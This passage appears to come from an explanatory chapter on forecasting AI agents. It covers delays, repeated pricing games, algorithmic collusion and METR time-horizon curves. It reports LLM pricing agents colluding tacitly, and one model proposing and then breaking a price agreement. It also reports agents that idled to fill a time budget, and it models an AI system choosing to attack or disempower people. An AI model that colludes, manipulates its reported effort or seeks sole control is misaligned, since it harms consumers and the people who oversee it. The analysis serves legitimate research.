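In the models so far, the agent mostly sees the present state and decides and acts at once, but in a shop each of these steps can take time. The till may report sales a day late (a delay in observing), the agent may think for ten minutes about a supplier's offer (a delay in deciding), and the lemonade may arrive three days after the order (a delay in taking effect). *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which puts language-model agents into games that run on a live clock, uses the term "action age" for the time from an observation to when the resulting action takes effect.

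### Keeping pending actions in the state

The shop's state has to include orders that haven't arrived yet. If every order takes d days to arrive, these are the last d orders, and adding them to the state makes the model an ordinary Markov decision process again. Adding the last d orders also works when the stock count is d days old, because the old count and the orders since then determine the probabilities for today's stock. If both delays occur, they add up, because the state keeps changing from the agent's last observation until its action takes effect.

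Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) proved in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* that a process with constant or random delays reduces to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. Their result also covers costs that are charged late, as long as the modeller discounts them properly. If a supplier bills the shop $100 after 30 days and γ is 0.99 per day, the modeller can enter a cost of about $74 on the day of the order.

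A fixed delay of d steps multiplies the number of states by the number of actions to the power d. With 101 stock levels, 101 possible orders and a three-day delay, the number of states rises from 101 to 101 × 101³, or about 104 million. With a ten-day delay, it is more than 10²².

Sometimes a much smaller state is enough. If customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery, the modeller needs only the total of the bottles in stock and on order, because everything now on order will have arrived by the time today's order does. If they buy elsewhere, the modeller again needs to know when each delivery will arrive.

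A known delay does little harm in a predictable world, because the agent can order earlier. Delay matters mainly because more random variation can build up before an order arrives. Suppose a shop's demand varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 5 bottles. An order that arrives at once has to cover one day's demand, while an order that takes three days has to cover four. The standard deviation of total demand over four days is 10 bottles, so the shop needs about twice the reserve.

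Ramstedt and Pal treated the time an agent takes to decide in the same way. In their model, the agent has exactly one step to choose an action, and its previous choice applies in the meantime, so the state consists of the original state and the pending action. They showed that this is equivalent to a constant delay of one step. A standard learning algorithm did worse on simulated robots under this rule. They attributed this to its having to learn from experience what a pending action does, which the modeller already knows. An algorithm with this knowledge built in learned faster, so some of the standard algorithm's loss came from ignoring the delay. On four of the six tasks, the new algorithm even beat the standard one working without the delay.

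### A resting point the system never reaches

Suppose the agent has to keep the drinks fridge at 4°C. For each degree that its thermometer reading is too high or too low, it moves the temperature b degrees an hour in the opposite direction, but the reading is τ hours old:

dT/dt = −b × (T(t − τ) − 4)

In a static model, we look for a constant temperature that satisfies this equation. The only one is 4°C, whatever τ is. Now suppose b is 0.5 per hour and the fridge has been at 5°C for many hours when the agent takes over.

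| Hours since the start | No delay | 1-hour delay | 4-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.22°C | 3.98°C | 3.50°C |
| 6 | 4.05°C | 3.99°C | 2.50°C |
| 14 | 4.00°C | 4.00°C | 6.04°C |
| 21 | 4.00°C | 4.00°C | 1.13°C |
| 36 | 4.00°C | 4.00°C | −1.50°C |

With a one-hour delay, the temperature dips to about 3.96°C and then settles. With a four-hour delay, the fridge reaches 4°C after two hours, but the agent doesn't see this until four hours later and keeps cooling. Each swing is about 38% larger than the one before. The static forecast still gives the correct equilibrium, but the temperature only passes through it during each swing.

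To find where the behaviour changes, we can try a deviation of the form e^(λt). The equation then requires λ = −b e^(−λτ). Writing z for −λτ turns this into

z e^(−z) = bτ

The temperature can return smoothly to 4°C only if z is real. For real z, the left side is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so the temperature overshoots if bτ is larger than that. A swing of constant size, sin(ωt), first satisfies the equation when ω = b and bτ = π/2, or about 1.57. Above that value, the swings grow. For b = 0.5, the temperature overshoots when the delay is longer than about 44 minutes, and the swings grow when it is longer than about 3.1 hours.

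With a four-hour delay, the agent could avoid the overshoot by correcting more gently, with b below about 0.092. It could also keep a record of its corrections and add their effect to the old reading to work out the current temperature. If nothing else affects the fridge, the temperature then follows the no-delay column. The record won't help if someone left the door open an hour ago, because the old reading doesn't show that yet. The growing swings come from an agent whose state doesn't include its recent corrections, so a forecaster needs to know whether the agent remembers what it has already done.

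### Regulators that react late

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies the same mathematics to institutions such as content moderators and financial supervisors. In this preprint, agents either conform or behave "radically", which pays more but risks punishment. The share of radical agents, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

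Here a is the extra benefit of radical behaviour, C is the loss from being punished, and p is the probability of punishment, which rises along an S-shaped curve with the share of radicals a time Δ ago. At the resting point between the two extremes, p equals a/C, so the expected loss from punishment equals the extra benefit. The delay doesn't move this point.

Small deviations from the resting point follow the fridge equation, with b = C x(1 − x) p′(x) evaluated at that point. In one example with a = 2 and C = 7, the resting point is about 63% radicals and becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.47 time units. The same formula gives a delay limit of about 0.25 time units for a regulator whose response is twice as sharp. Beyond the limit, the share of radicals keeps swinging, but Itkin proves that just past it the swings settle at a bounded size, unlike the fridge's.

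Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, running each condition 50 times for 500 steps. Fixed agents ignored the regulator. Reactive agents had no memory and followed a threshold rule based on the latest alarm level they could see. Learning agents used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps running estimates of the long-run value of each action. The table gives the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", meaning that radicals exceeded 40% of the population at some point in the second half of the run.

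| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin concludes that quick reaction to old signals causes the instability and that learning dampens it, because the learners' estimates still reflect past punishment. The comparison supports this for longer delays. Without any delay, though, only about 42% of the learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. The fixed agents were bound to be unaffected by delay, since they ignore the signal.

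The percentages also depend on the definition of "runaway". At a delay of 20 steps, the share of reactive-agent runs counted as runaway rises from 64% to 100% when the threshold is lowered from 50% to 30% radicals, although the order of the three groups stays the same. Even in runaway runs, the average share of radicals in the second half never exceeded 30%. At a delay of six steps, runaway was less common when the regulator also learned (20% instead of 32%), but with 50 runs this difference could be chance.

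Delay doesn't destabilise every system. Itkin cites work by Iijima on a class of models whose resting point stays stable however long the delay. A forecaster who knows a regulator is slow has reason to distrust a forecast of steady compliance, but can't conclude from the delay alone that compliance will rise and fall.

### Does the world wait for a capable agent?

A modeller can ignore the time an agent takes to decide if the agent thinks fast enough. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tested this in three games, in which the agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner. The game moved on after the agent had generated a set number of tokens. If the agent hadn't answered by then, the game used a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and each agent played 32 times in each setting.

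The score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the allowance was cut from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000. It often carried out a good plan for a position that no longer existed. An agent that had to answer within each step coped with the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The score of the system that ran both kinds of thinking in parallel fell from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

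The researchers repeated the test with a real clock and six minutes per move. The planning agent scored 0.12 on the road, 0.04 with the snake and 0.00 in the kitchen. An agent can therefore fall behind even when its environment changes slowly. But these were 2025 models, and a model that needs fewer tokens or runs on faster hardware would have more time to spare.

A more recent paper, *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), separates poor decisions from late ones. An agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 96% of the time in a replay and 29% of the time live. The same information arrived at the same moments in both conditions, but in the live one the opportunity to respond could pass before the agent acted. In one task, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. It picked the right spot for the picture it had seen, but the balloon had moved away by the time the click arrived.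 Using a fresh picture to locate the balloon raised success from 0% to 100%.

Current models also have trouble scheduling their actions. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements on 10 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models each did so on 8. With so few tasks, the difference between the models means little, but all three failed at least a third of the tasks.

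### Judging how long something will take

An agent that knew how long its work would take could allow for the delay. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to predict their own running time on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research, and then timed them in separate runs without a limit. Predictions were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Most predictions were too high. The median prediction was 15 minutes for each model, while the median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively.

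Overestimates can cause problems too. If a supplier's offer expires in 15 minutes, an agent that needs 6 minutes to handle it but expects to need 18 may not start.

Keeping to a given time is a different skill. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept. The agents also relied heavily on timestamps and similar cues. When asked afterwards how long a task had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with these cues in the record and 5.38 after the researchers removed them.

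These tests concern the agent's own work. How long a background job takes, such as compiling a program, may also depend on things the agent can't see when it starts the job. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) argues that no estimate made beforehand can determine how long such a job will take, but that the running program often has this information. For example, a compiler could report that it is on file 40 of 66, but the software around the agent may have turned off the progress counter.

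Agents also have to decide what to do while they wait. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and delayed the results of their tool calls. The best model, GPT-4.1, fully completed 38% of the 712 cases. A common mistake was to continue a task before the result it depended on had come back. The models were mostly older ones, and the test measured whether they could wait or switch tasks, not whether they could estimate durations.

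Agents also mishandle old results. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models in conversations with gaps between messages and found that they often ignored the time that had passed. Some relied on outdated results, and others looked up information again when what they had was still current.

An agent that waits for an event adds its own delay. On the tasks it completed successfully in *SentinelBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 took an average of 73 seconds to react when it slept between checks and 81 seconds when it used a cheaper tool that waited for the event.

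### Comparing the delay with the pace of change

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the situation changes. A forecaster should therefore add up the delays in observing, deciding and taking effect, and compare the total with the time the situation takes to change appreciably. In the fridge example that time is 1/b, or two hours, and bτ is the delay divided by it. The limits of 0.37 and 1.57 are specific to that equation, but in other cases too, the total delay is usually safe to ignore if it is much shorter than the time of change, and not if the two are similar.

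How much delay an agent can tolerate depends partly on how strongly it acts. If it corrects the fridge's temperature five times as strongly, the temperature changes five times as fast, and the longest delay it can tolerate falls to a fifth. A more forceful agent, or a stricter regulator, may therefore need more recent information than a gentle one.

Six minutes of thought make no difference to a shop that orders once a day, and neither does an 80-second reaction time when an offer stands until noon. A three-day delivery delay is harmless if demand drifts over several months. But with the same delay in a two-day heatwave, an agent that orders extra lemonade on the first hot morning will receive it after the heatwave has ended.

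## Adding other agents that respond

A rival next door can match the shop agent's price cut the next morning, whereas a heatwave doesn't react to how much lemonade the agent orders. A one-shot model leaves out responses like the rival's, and including them can reverse its forecast.

### One round and many rounds

Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price every morning without seeing the other's choice. Each shop earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one shop sets a low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 5, while the other earns 0. This pattern of payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

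If the shops play once, the low price is better whatever the rival does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival charges the high price, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival charges the low price. Both shops therefore charge the low price and each earn 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose the game never ends, and each shop keeps its price high until someone undercuts, then charges the low price forever. A shop that sticks to the high price earns 3/(1 − γ) in total. A shop that undercuts today earns 5 now and 1 on every later day, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that undercutting doesn't pay if

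3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ

which means that γ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the high price is therefore an equilibrium, although nothing about a single morning has changed. The threat is credible because the low price is the best reply to a rival that will charge the low price forever.

Milder threats require more patience. If the punishment lasts two days and the shops then return to the high price, γ must be at least 0.62. With three days, about 0.54 is enough. Slow detection raises the required patience more. If a shop can undercut for a week before its rival notices, γ⁷ must be at least 0.5, so the daily γ must be at least about 0.906.

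In theory, a known end date rules out cooperation. On the last day there is no future cooperation to protect, so both shops charge the low price. Nothing they do the day before can change that, so they charge the low price then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The end date therefore changes the forecast for the whole year, whereas in the advertising example it affected only the last few weeks of a long plan. If the game has a 10% chance of ending each day, the shops never know which day is the last, and they can cooperate as they would with γ = 0.9. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the agents believe about the end date, as well as how long the game actually lasts.

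### Too many equilibria

Patience makes the high price possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two shops that charge the low price every day are also in equilibrium at γ = 0.9, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose the first shop undercuts every other day and the second always charges the high price, so that the first averages 4 a day and the second 1.5. The second shop accepts this if the alternative is 1 a day forever, and the arrangement is an equilibrium when γ is at least about 0.84.

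The folk theorem generalises this. In its usual form, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against the worst the others can do. In the pricing game, that means any achievable pair of averages that are both above 1. Games with three or more players need a further technical condition.

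The one-shot model gives a single prediction, which may be wrong. The repeated model is more realistic but rules out much less. To choose among its equilibria, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as what the shops charged last month, whether they can talk to each other, or how they learned to set prices.

### What pricing algorithms learned

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find the cooperative outcome on their own. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a separate Q-learning program set each firm's price. Each program chose among 15 prices based only on both firms' prices in the previous period, and the programs could not communicate. They chose at random at first and gradually experimented less. Their γ was 0.95. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm would charge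 about 47% above cost, and a monopolist's markup would be about twice as large.

The programs' prices usually settled between the one-shot equilibrium price and the monopoly price. On a scale where 0 is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly profit, their profits reached 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how they learned. Nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts, but when one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level.

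Less patient programs colluded less, as the theory predicts, but there was no sharp threshold. In this market, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price only if γ is at least about 0.4. The programs' profits began to fall at values of γ well above that. At γ = 0.35 the profit measure was still 0.16, though up to 0.12 of this could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

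The outcome also depended on which programs had learned together. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner and stopped all experimentation, the profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A forecaster who had studied each program thoroughly, but not the two together, would have been badly wrong about profits in the first weeks of the new market.

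### How long does learning take?

With a medium amount of experimentation, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years if each period is an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, contrasts this with a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. Margins there rose by almost a third over a couple of years after nearby competitors adopted pricing software. They did not change significantly at stations that adopted the software when their competitors did not. The field evidence fits the idea that the programs respond to each other, but the simulated programs learn far too slowly to explain the rise in margins.

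Calvano and colleagues had pointed out that their programs began to raise profits long before they settled, and that firms could train programs before using them. They also expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. Frick tested one that updates its estimates for many similar prices at once instead of one price at a time. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the cases tested, the rival had learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. Where a price cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

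Frick's algorithm maximises average reward, partly because discounting is awkward when periods are short. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per half hour, a dollar a year from now is worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ dollars today, and no real firm discounts the future that steeply.

Some researchers doubt that the high prices in these simulations are collusion. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute them to programs that haven't explored enough. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough don't collude. It also cites work in which collusion breaks down when programs move from their training environment to a different market.

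The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If punishment keeps prices high, a cleverer rival has no reason to undercut, and prices should stay up. If the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable, one program that experiments well could bring prices down. Calvano and colleagues found evidence against the second explanation in their simulations. In the case they examined most closely, each program played a best reply to the other in about half the runs, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not doing so.

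A static forecast can also correctly predict where agents will end up but be useless for predicting what they do before then. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies Q-learning programs that can't remember past prices and so can't punish anyone. In a class of pricing games, these programs should reach the one-shot equilibrium if they explore enough, but when γ is high, the time they need grows faster than exponentially.

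### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods per run. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods. Each agent also wrote notes for its next decision. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

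Prices rose above the one-shot level under both versions of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was the main goal, and led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other pointed out that a seller with a lower price usually sells more, and led to lower prices than the first. Questioning showed that agents given the first version already knew this, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasised. Because the payoffs were the same in both cases, a forecaster who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted which group would charge more.

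To test what drove the prices, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. They report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for agents told to discount the future.

In other experiments, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' patience by setting each agent's time horizon in its instructions. Their paper, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Below, "short-sighted" agents are those that were instructed to care about immediate profit.

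| Sellers | Price above the one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

The one-shot model predicts the first row almost exactly. It also comes close for five patient sellers, though only within the length of the experiment. The second row is harder to explain with the simple threshold, because a short-sighted seller should always undercut and a patient one should expect that. One possible explanation is that a short-sighted seller still charges more when its rival does, so a patient seller can raise both prices by raising its own first.

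When one agent could see less market data than the other, two sellers' prices were only 7% above the one-shot level, down from 22%, probably because an agent that can't see a price cut can't punish it. A difference in model size had almost no effect. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, and prices ended up 21% above that level.

Agents can collude in ways other than setting high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several products divided the market between them. A forecaster might miss this if they were watching for a common minimum price, like the one GPT-5.6 Sol proposed and then broke in the vending competition.

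### Learning that goes round in circles

The stationary planning model also fails when a rival learns. The shop agent can include yesterday's prices in its state, but the effect of its own price today depends on a rule that the rival is still revising. Calvano and colleagues note that Q-learning programs are not guaranteed to settle when several learn together, and theirs did so only once they had almost stopped experimenting. Even then, about 36% of the runs in their main example ended in a repeating cycle of prices instead of a constant price.

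In some games, the learners keep changing their behavior even when they don't experiment. Suppose that every week the shop agent and its rival each promote either lemonade or iced tea. If they promote the same drink, the agent gains 1 and the rival loses 1. If they promote different drinks, the payoffs are reversed. This is matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is for both to choose each drink with probability 1/2.

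Let x be the agent's probability of promoting lemonade and y the rival's. Suppose each player gradually shifts towards whichever drink does better against the other's present mix. A standard model of this kind of learning is

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

If the agent starts at x = 0.7 and the rival at y = 0.5, the rival moves towards iced tea to avoid the agent. The agent follows, the rival moves back to lemonade, and so on. Under these equations the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. It is 0.0525 at the start and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach the equilibrium. Each probability keeps swinging between 0.3 and 0.7.

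The equilibrium gives the right average. Over a full cycle, the odds x/(1 − x) return to where they started, which is possible only if y averages 1/2. By the same argument, x also averages 1/2. A forecaster who uses the equilibrium will be right about how often each shop promotes lemonade over many cycles, but wrong about the chances in most weeks. If the shops adjust in weekly jumps instead of continuously, the swings grow.

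A better learning rule may fix the problem in this game, but no rule can fix it in every game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove consider rules that determine the players' next mix of actions from their current one. They prove that for some games, every such rule has starting points from which play never converges to a Nash equilibrium. A related result covers approximate equilibria.

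The theorem concerns only some games. In the one-round pricing game, the low price is better whatever the rival does, so two players who learn as in the promotion example and ignore the effect on later rounds will end up charging the low price. The equilibrium is a safer forecast in such a game than in one where each player's best choice keeps changing with the other's.

### When one side is losing its advantage

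Repetition can sustain cooperation because each side can punish the other later, but it may fail to do so when the balance of power is shifting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observes that war harms both sides, so under broad conditions there is some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon then asks why they might fail to reach it, even if they agree about each other's strength and know each other's aims.

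Suppose two sides divide a resource worth 1 in every period, and γ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight, each side loses 0.5 once and the winner takes everything from then on. One side has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 40% chance from the next period onwards.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5, and the rising side can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, for a total of 9 out of 10. A static model therefore predicts peace, because any permanent split that gives the declining side between 0.75 and 0.85 per period is better for both than fighting.

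But the rising side can't be held to such a split. From the next period on, the declining side could get only 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 by fighting, so the rising side will offer it no more than that, or 0.35 per period. The most the rising side can do to keep the peace now is to give up the whole resource for one period. The declining side then gets

1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15

which is much less than 7.5, so it attacks. Fearon stresses that it doesn't attack because it fears a later attack. It attacks because of the peace it would have to accept once the other side is stronger.

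In general, if the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ and fighting costs the declining side c, the declining side attacks when

γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)²

The formula assumes that the declining side would still get a positive share later. In the example, the formula's left side is 0.34 and its right side is 0.005.

Patience makes this problem worse. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining side attacks if γ is above about 0.52. In the pricing game, cooperation became possible once γ reached 0.5. Agents with γ = 0.9 could therefore keep prices high for years in the pricing game but fight at the first opportunity in this one.

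The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 80% to 40% in 15 equal steps instead of one. The rising side can then avoid war by conceding 99% of the resource in the first period and gradually less after that. A forecaster who knew only the starting and final balance of power couldn't tell the gradual shift from the sudden one.

The rising side may also gain by limiting its own growth. If it could cap its later chance of winning at about 22.8%, the declining side would have no reason to attack, and the rising side would get 2.5 instead of 1.5. Fearon compares this with the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. He thinks fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

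Fearon treats first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory as commitment problems separate from preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all three. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligent AI. A state that expects a rival to build it first is in the position of the declining side, and the post concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

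### Humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to study conflict between people and AI systems. They argue that under present law, the two sides will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would greatly harm both.

Their remedy is to give AI systems some of the private-law rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. If an AI system can own what it earns and rely on people to keep their contracts, both sides have something to lose by fighting. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post on the same subject, accepts their account of the dilemma and notes that hardly anyone else has modelled it formally.

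An objection follows from Fearon's discussion of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't make them cooperate, however long they expect to live, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Similarly, suppose an AI system would get 3 per period from peaceful trade and 5 per period from sole control. An attack succeeds with probability q, and if it fails the system gets nothing more. With a discount factor of γ, attacking is worth 5q/(1 − γ) and trading is worth 3/(1 − γ), so the system attacks if q is above 0.6. This threshold doesn't depend on γ, so making the system more patient doesn't change its choice.

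The same example shows how rights could work. If trade with people were worth more than 5 per period, the system would never gain by attacking, even if it were certain to win. So a defender of the proposal has to show that a very capable system would still get more from trading with people than from taking what they have. This is most plausible while the system depends on people for electricity, repairs and chips.

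Growing capability also raises Fearon's problem. If q is 0.3 today and people expect it to reach 0.8, a contract signed today protects them only while whoever enforces it would defeat the system, so they may prefer to act while they are still stronger. The system faces a similar risk in the meantime, because the legislature that grants its rights can withdraw them.

Thorstad's objection to theorems about power-seeking also applies to these payoffs, because a system with other goals might not regard sole control as the best outcome. If it values trade at 3 and sole control at 2, it has no reason to attack, and people who know this have much less reason to attack first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma only if the goals really conflict or people wrongly believe they do.

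## Checking a constant-rate model against the record of AI agents

A simple dynamic model assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. This model can be tested on thousands of recorded runs, most of them from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Models of contracts between people and AI systems are much more complex, and nobody can yet check them against experience.

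METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve passes through 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best agents' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These horizons are in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon also does not measure how far ahead an agent plans.

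### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, looked for a simple rule behind these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. Let λ be the chance of failing in the next minute of human task time, given no failure so far, and let S(t) be the chance of getting through t minutes. Then

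dS/dt = −λS, so S(t) = e^(−λt)

This falls to one half when t = (ln 2)/λ. If we call that time h, the curve becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under a constant-rate model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 2-hour horizon then has about a 0.58% chance of failing in each minute and completes a 4-hour task 25% of the time.

Such a curve would arise if a task were a chain of steps, the agent had to get every step right, and it could not recover from a mistake. For any agent, the 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By eye, his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one free parameter instead of two.

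People did not fit the constant-rate model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

### A rate that falls

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, has a standard next step. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, k:

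S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, the rate after 100 minutes is about a sixth of the rate after one minute.

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every agent. Because of this result, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord gives k as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and notes that k hardly changed as agents improved. The table shows what each value implies for a 50% horizon of 2 hours.

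| | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

For tasks of one to four hours, the first two columns differ by at most about 10 percentage points, so a forecaster could use either. At eight hours, one column gives three times the success rate of the other, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. The last entry for people, 0.08 seconds, is absurd because no useful task is that short. It comes from extending a curve far below the task lengths for which anyone has data.

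The choice of curve affects how soon to expect reliable agents. If the 99% horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach today's 50% horizon in about three and a half years under the constant-rate model (about six doublings) and in about six years with k = 0.6 (about ten doublings). Progress may have been faster since 2024, which would shorten both estimates.

The Weibull curve isn't the only candidate. METR fits a log-logistic curve,

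S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. Hamilton found that it fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

Even the table's figure of 0.6 is uncertain. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most advanced agents. With k = 0.9, an agent with a 2-hour horizon succeeds on 9% of 8-hour tasks, which is close to the constant-rate forecast.

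### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Zhao mainly objects to the conclusion that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, because METR's curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks rather than tracking one task from beginning to end.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length suit an agent well and half suit it badly. Its half-life is 8 hours on the tasks that suit it and 45 minutes on the others, and its failure rate is constant within each task.

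| Task length | Tasks that suit the agent | Tasks that don't | All tasks | Single half-life of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 40% | 66% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 2% | 37% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | Under 1% | 25% | 6% |

The success rate for all tasks falls more slowly than any constant rate allows. The agent fails at nearly all the unsuitable tasks once they are 4 hours long, so from that length on, the overall success rate mostly reflects the suitable ones. An analyst who saw only the column for all tasks would fit a Weibull curve with k well below 1 and wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

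Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can come from tasks with constant rates, given a suitable mix of difficulties. The same curve can also come from tasks with rising rates, so a fitted curve can't rule them out, though it can rule out rates that fall too fast. With β = 0.8, for instance, k within each task could be 0.8 (a falling rate), 1 (constant) or 2 (rising), and METR couldn't tell these cases apart by adding more tasks.

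Tasks do differ this much in practice. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belonged to would help a forecaster far more than knowing the exact value of k.

### What repeated runs add

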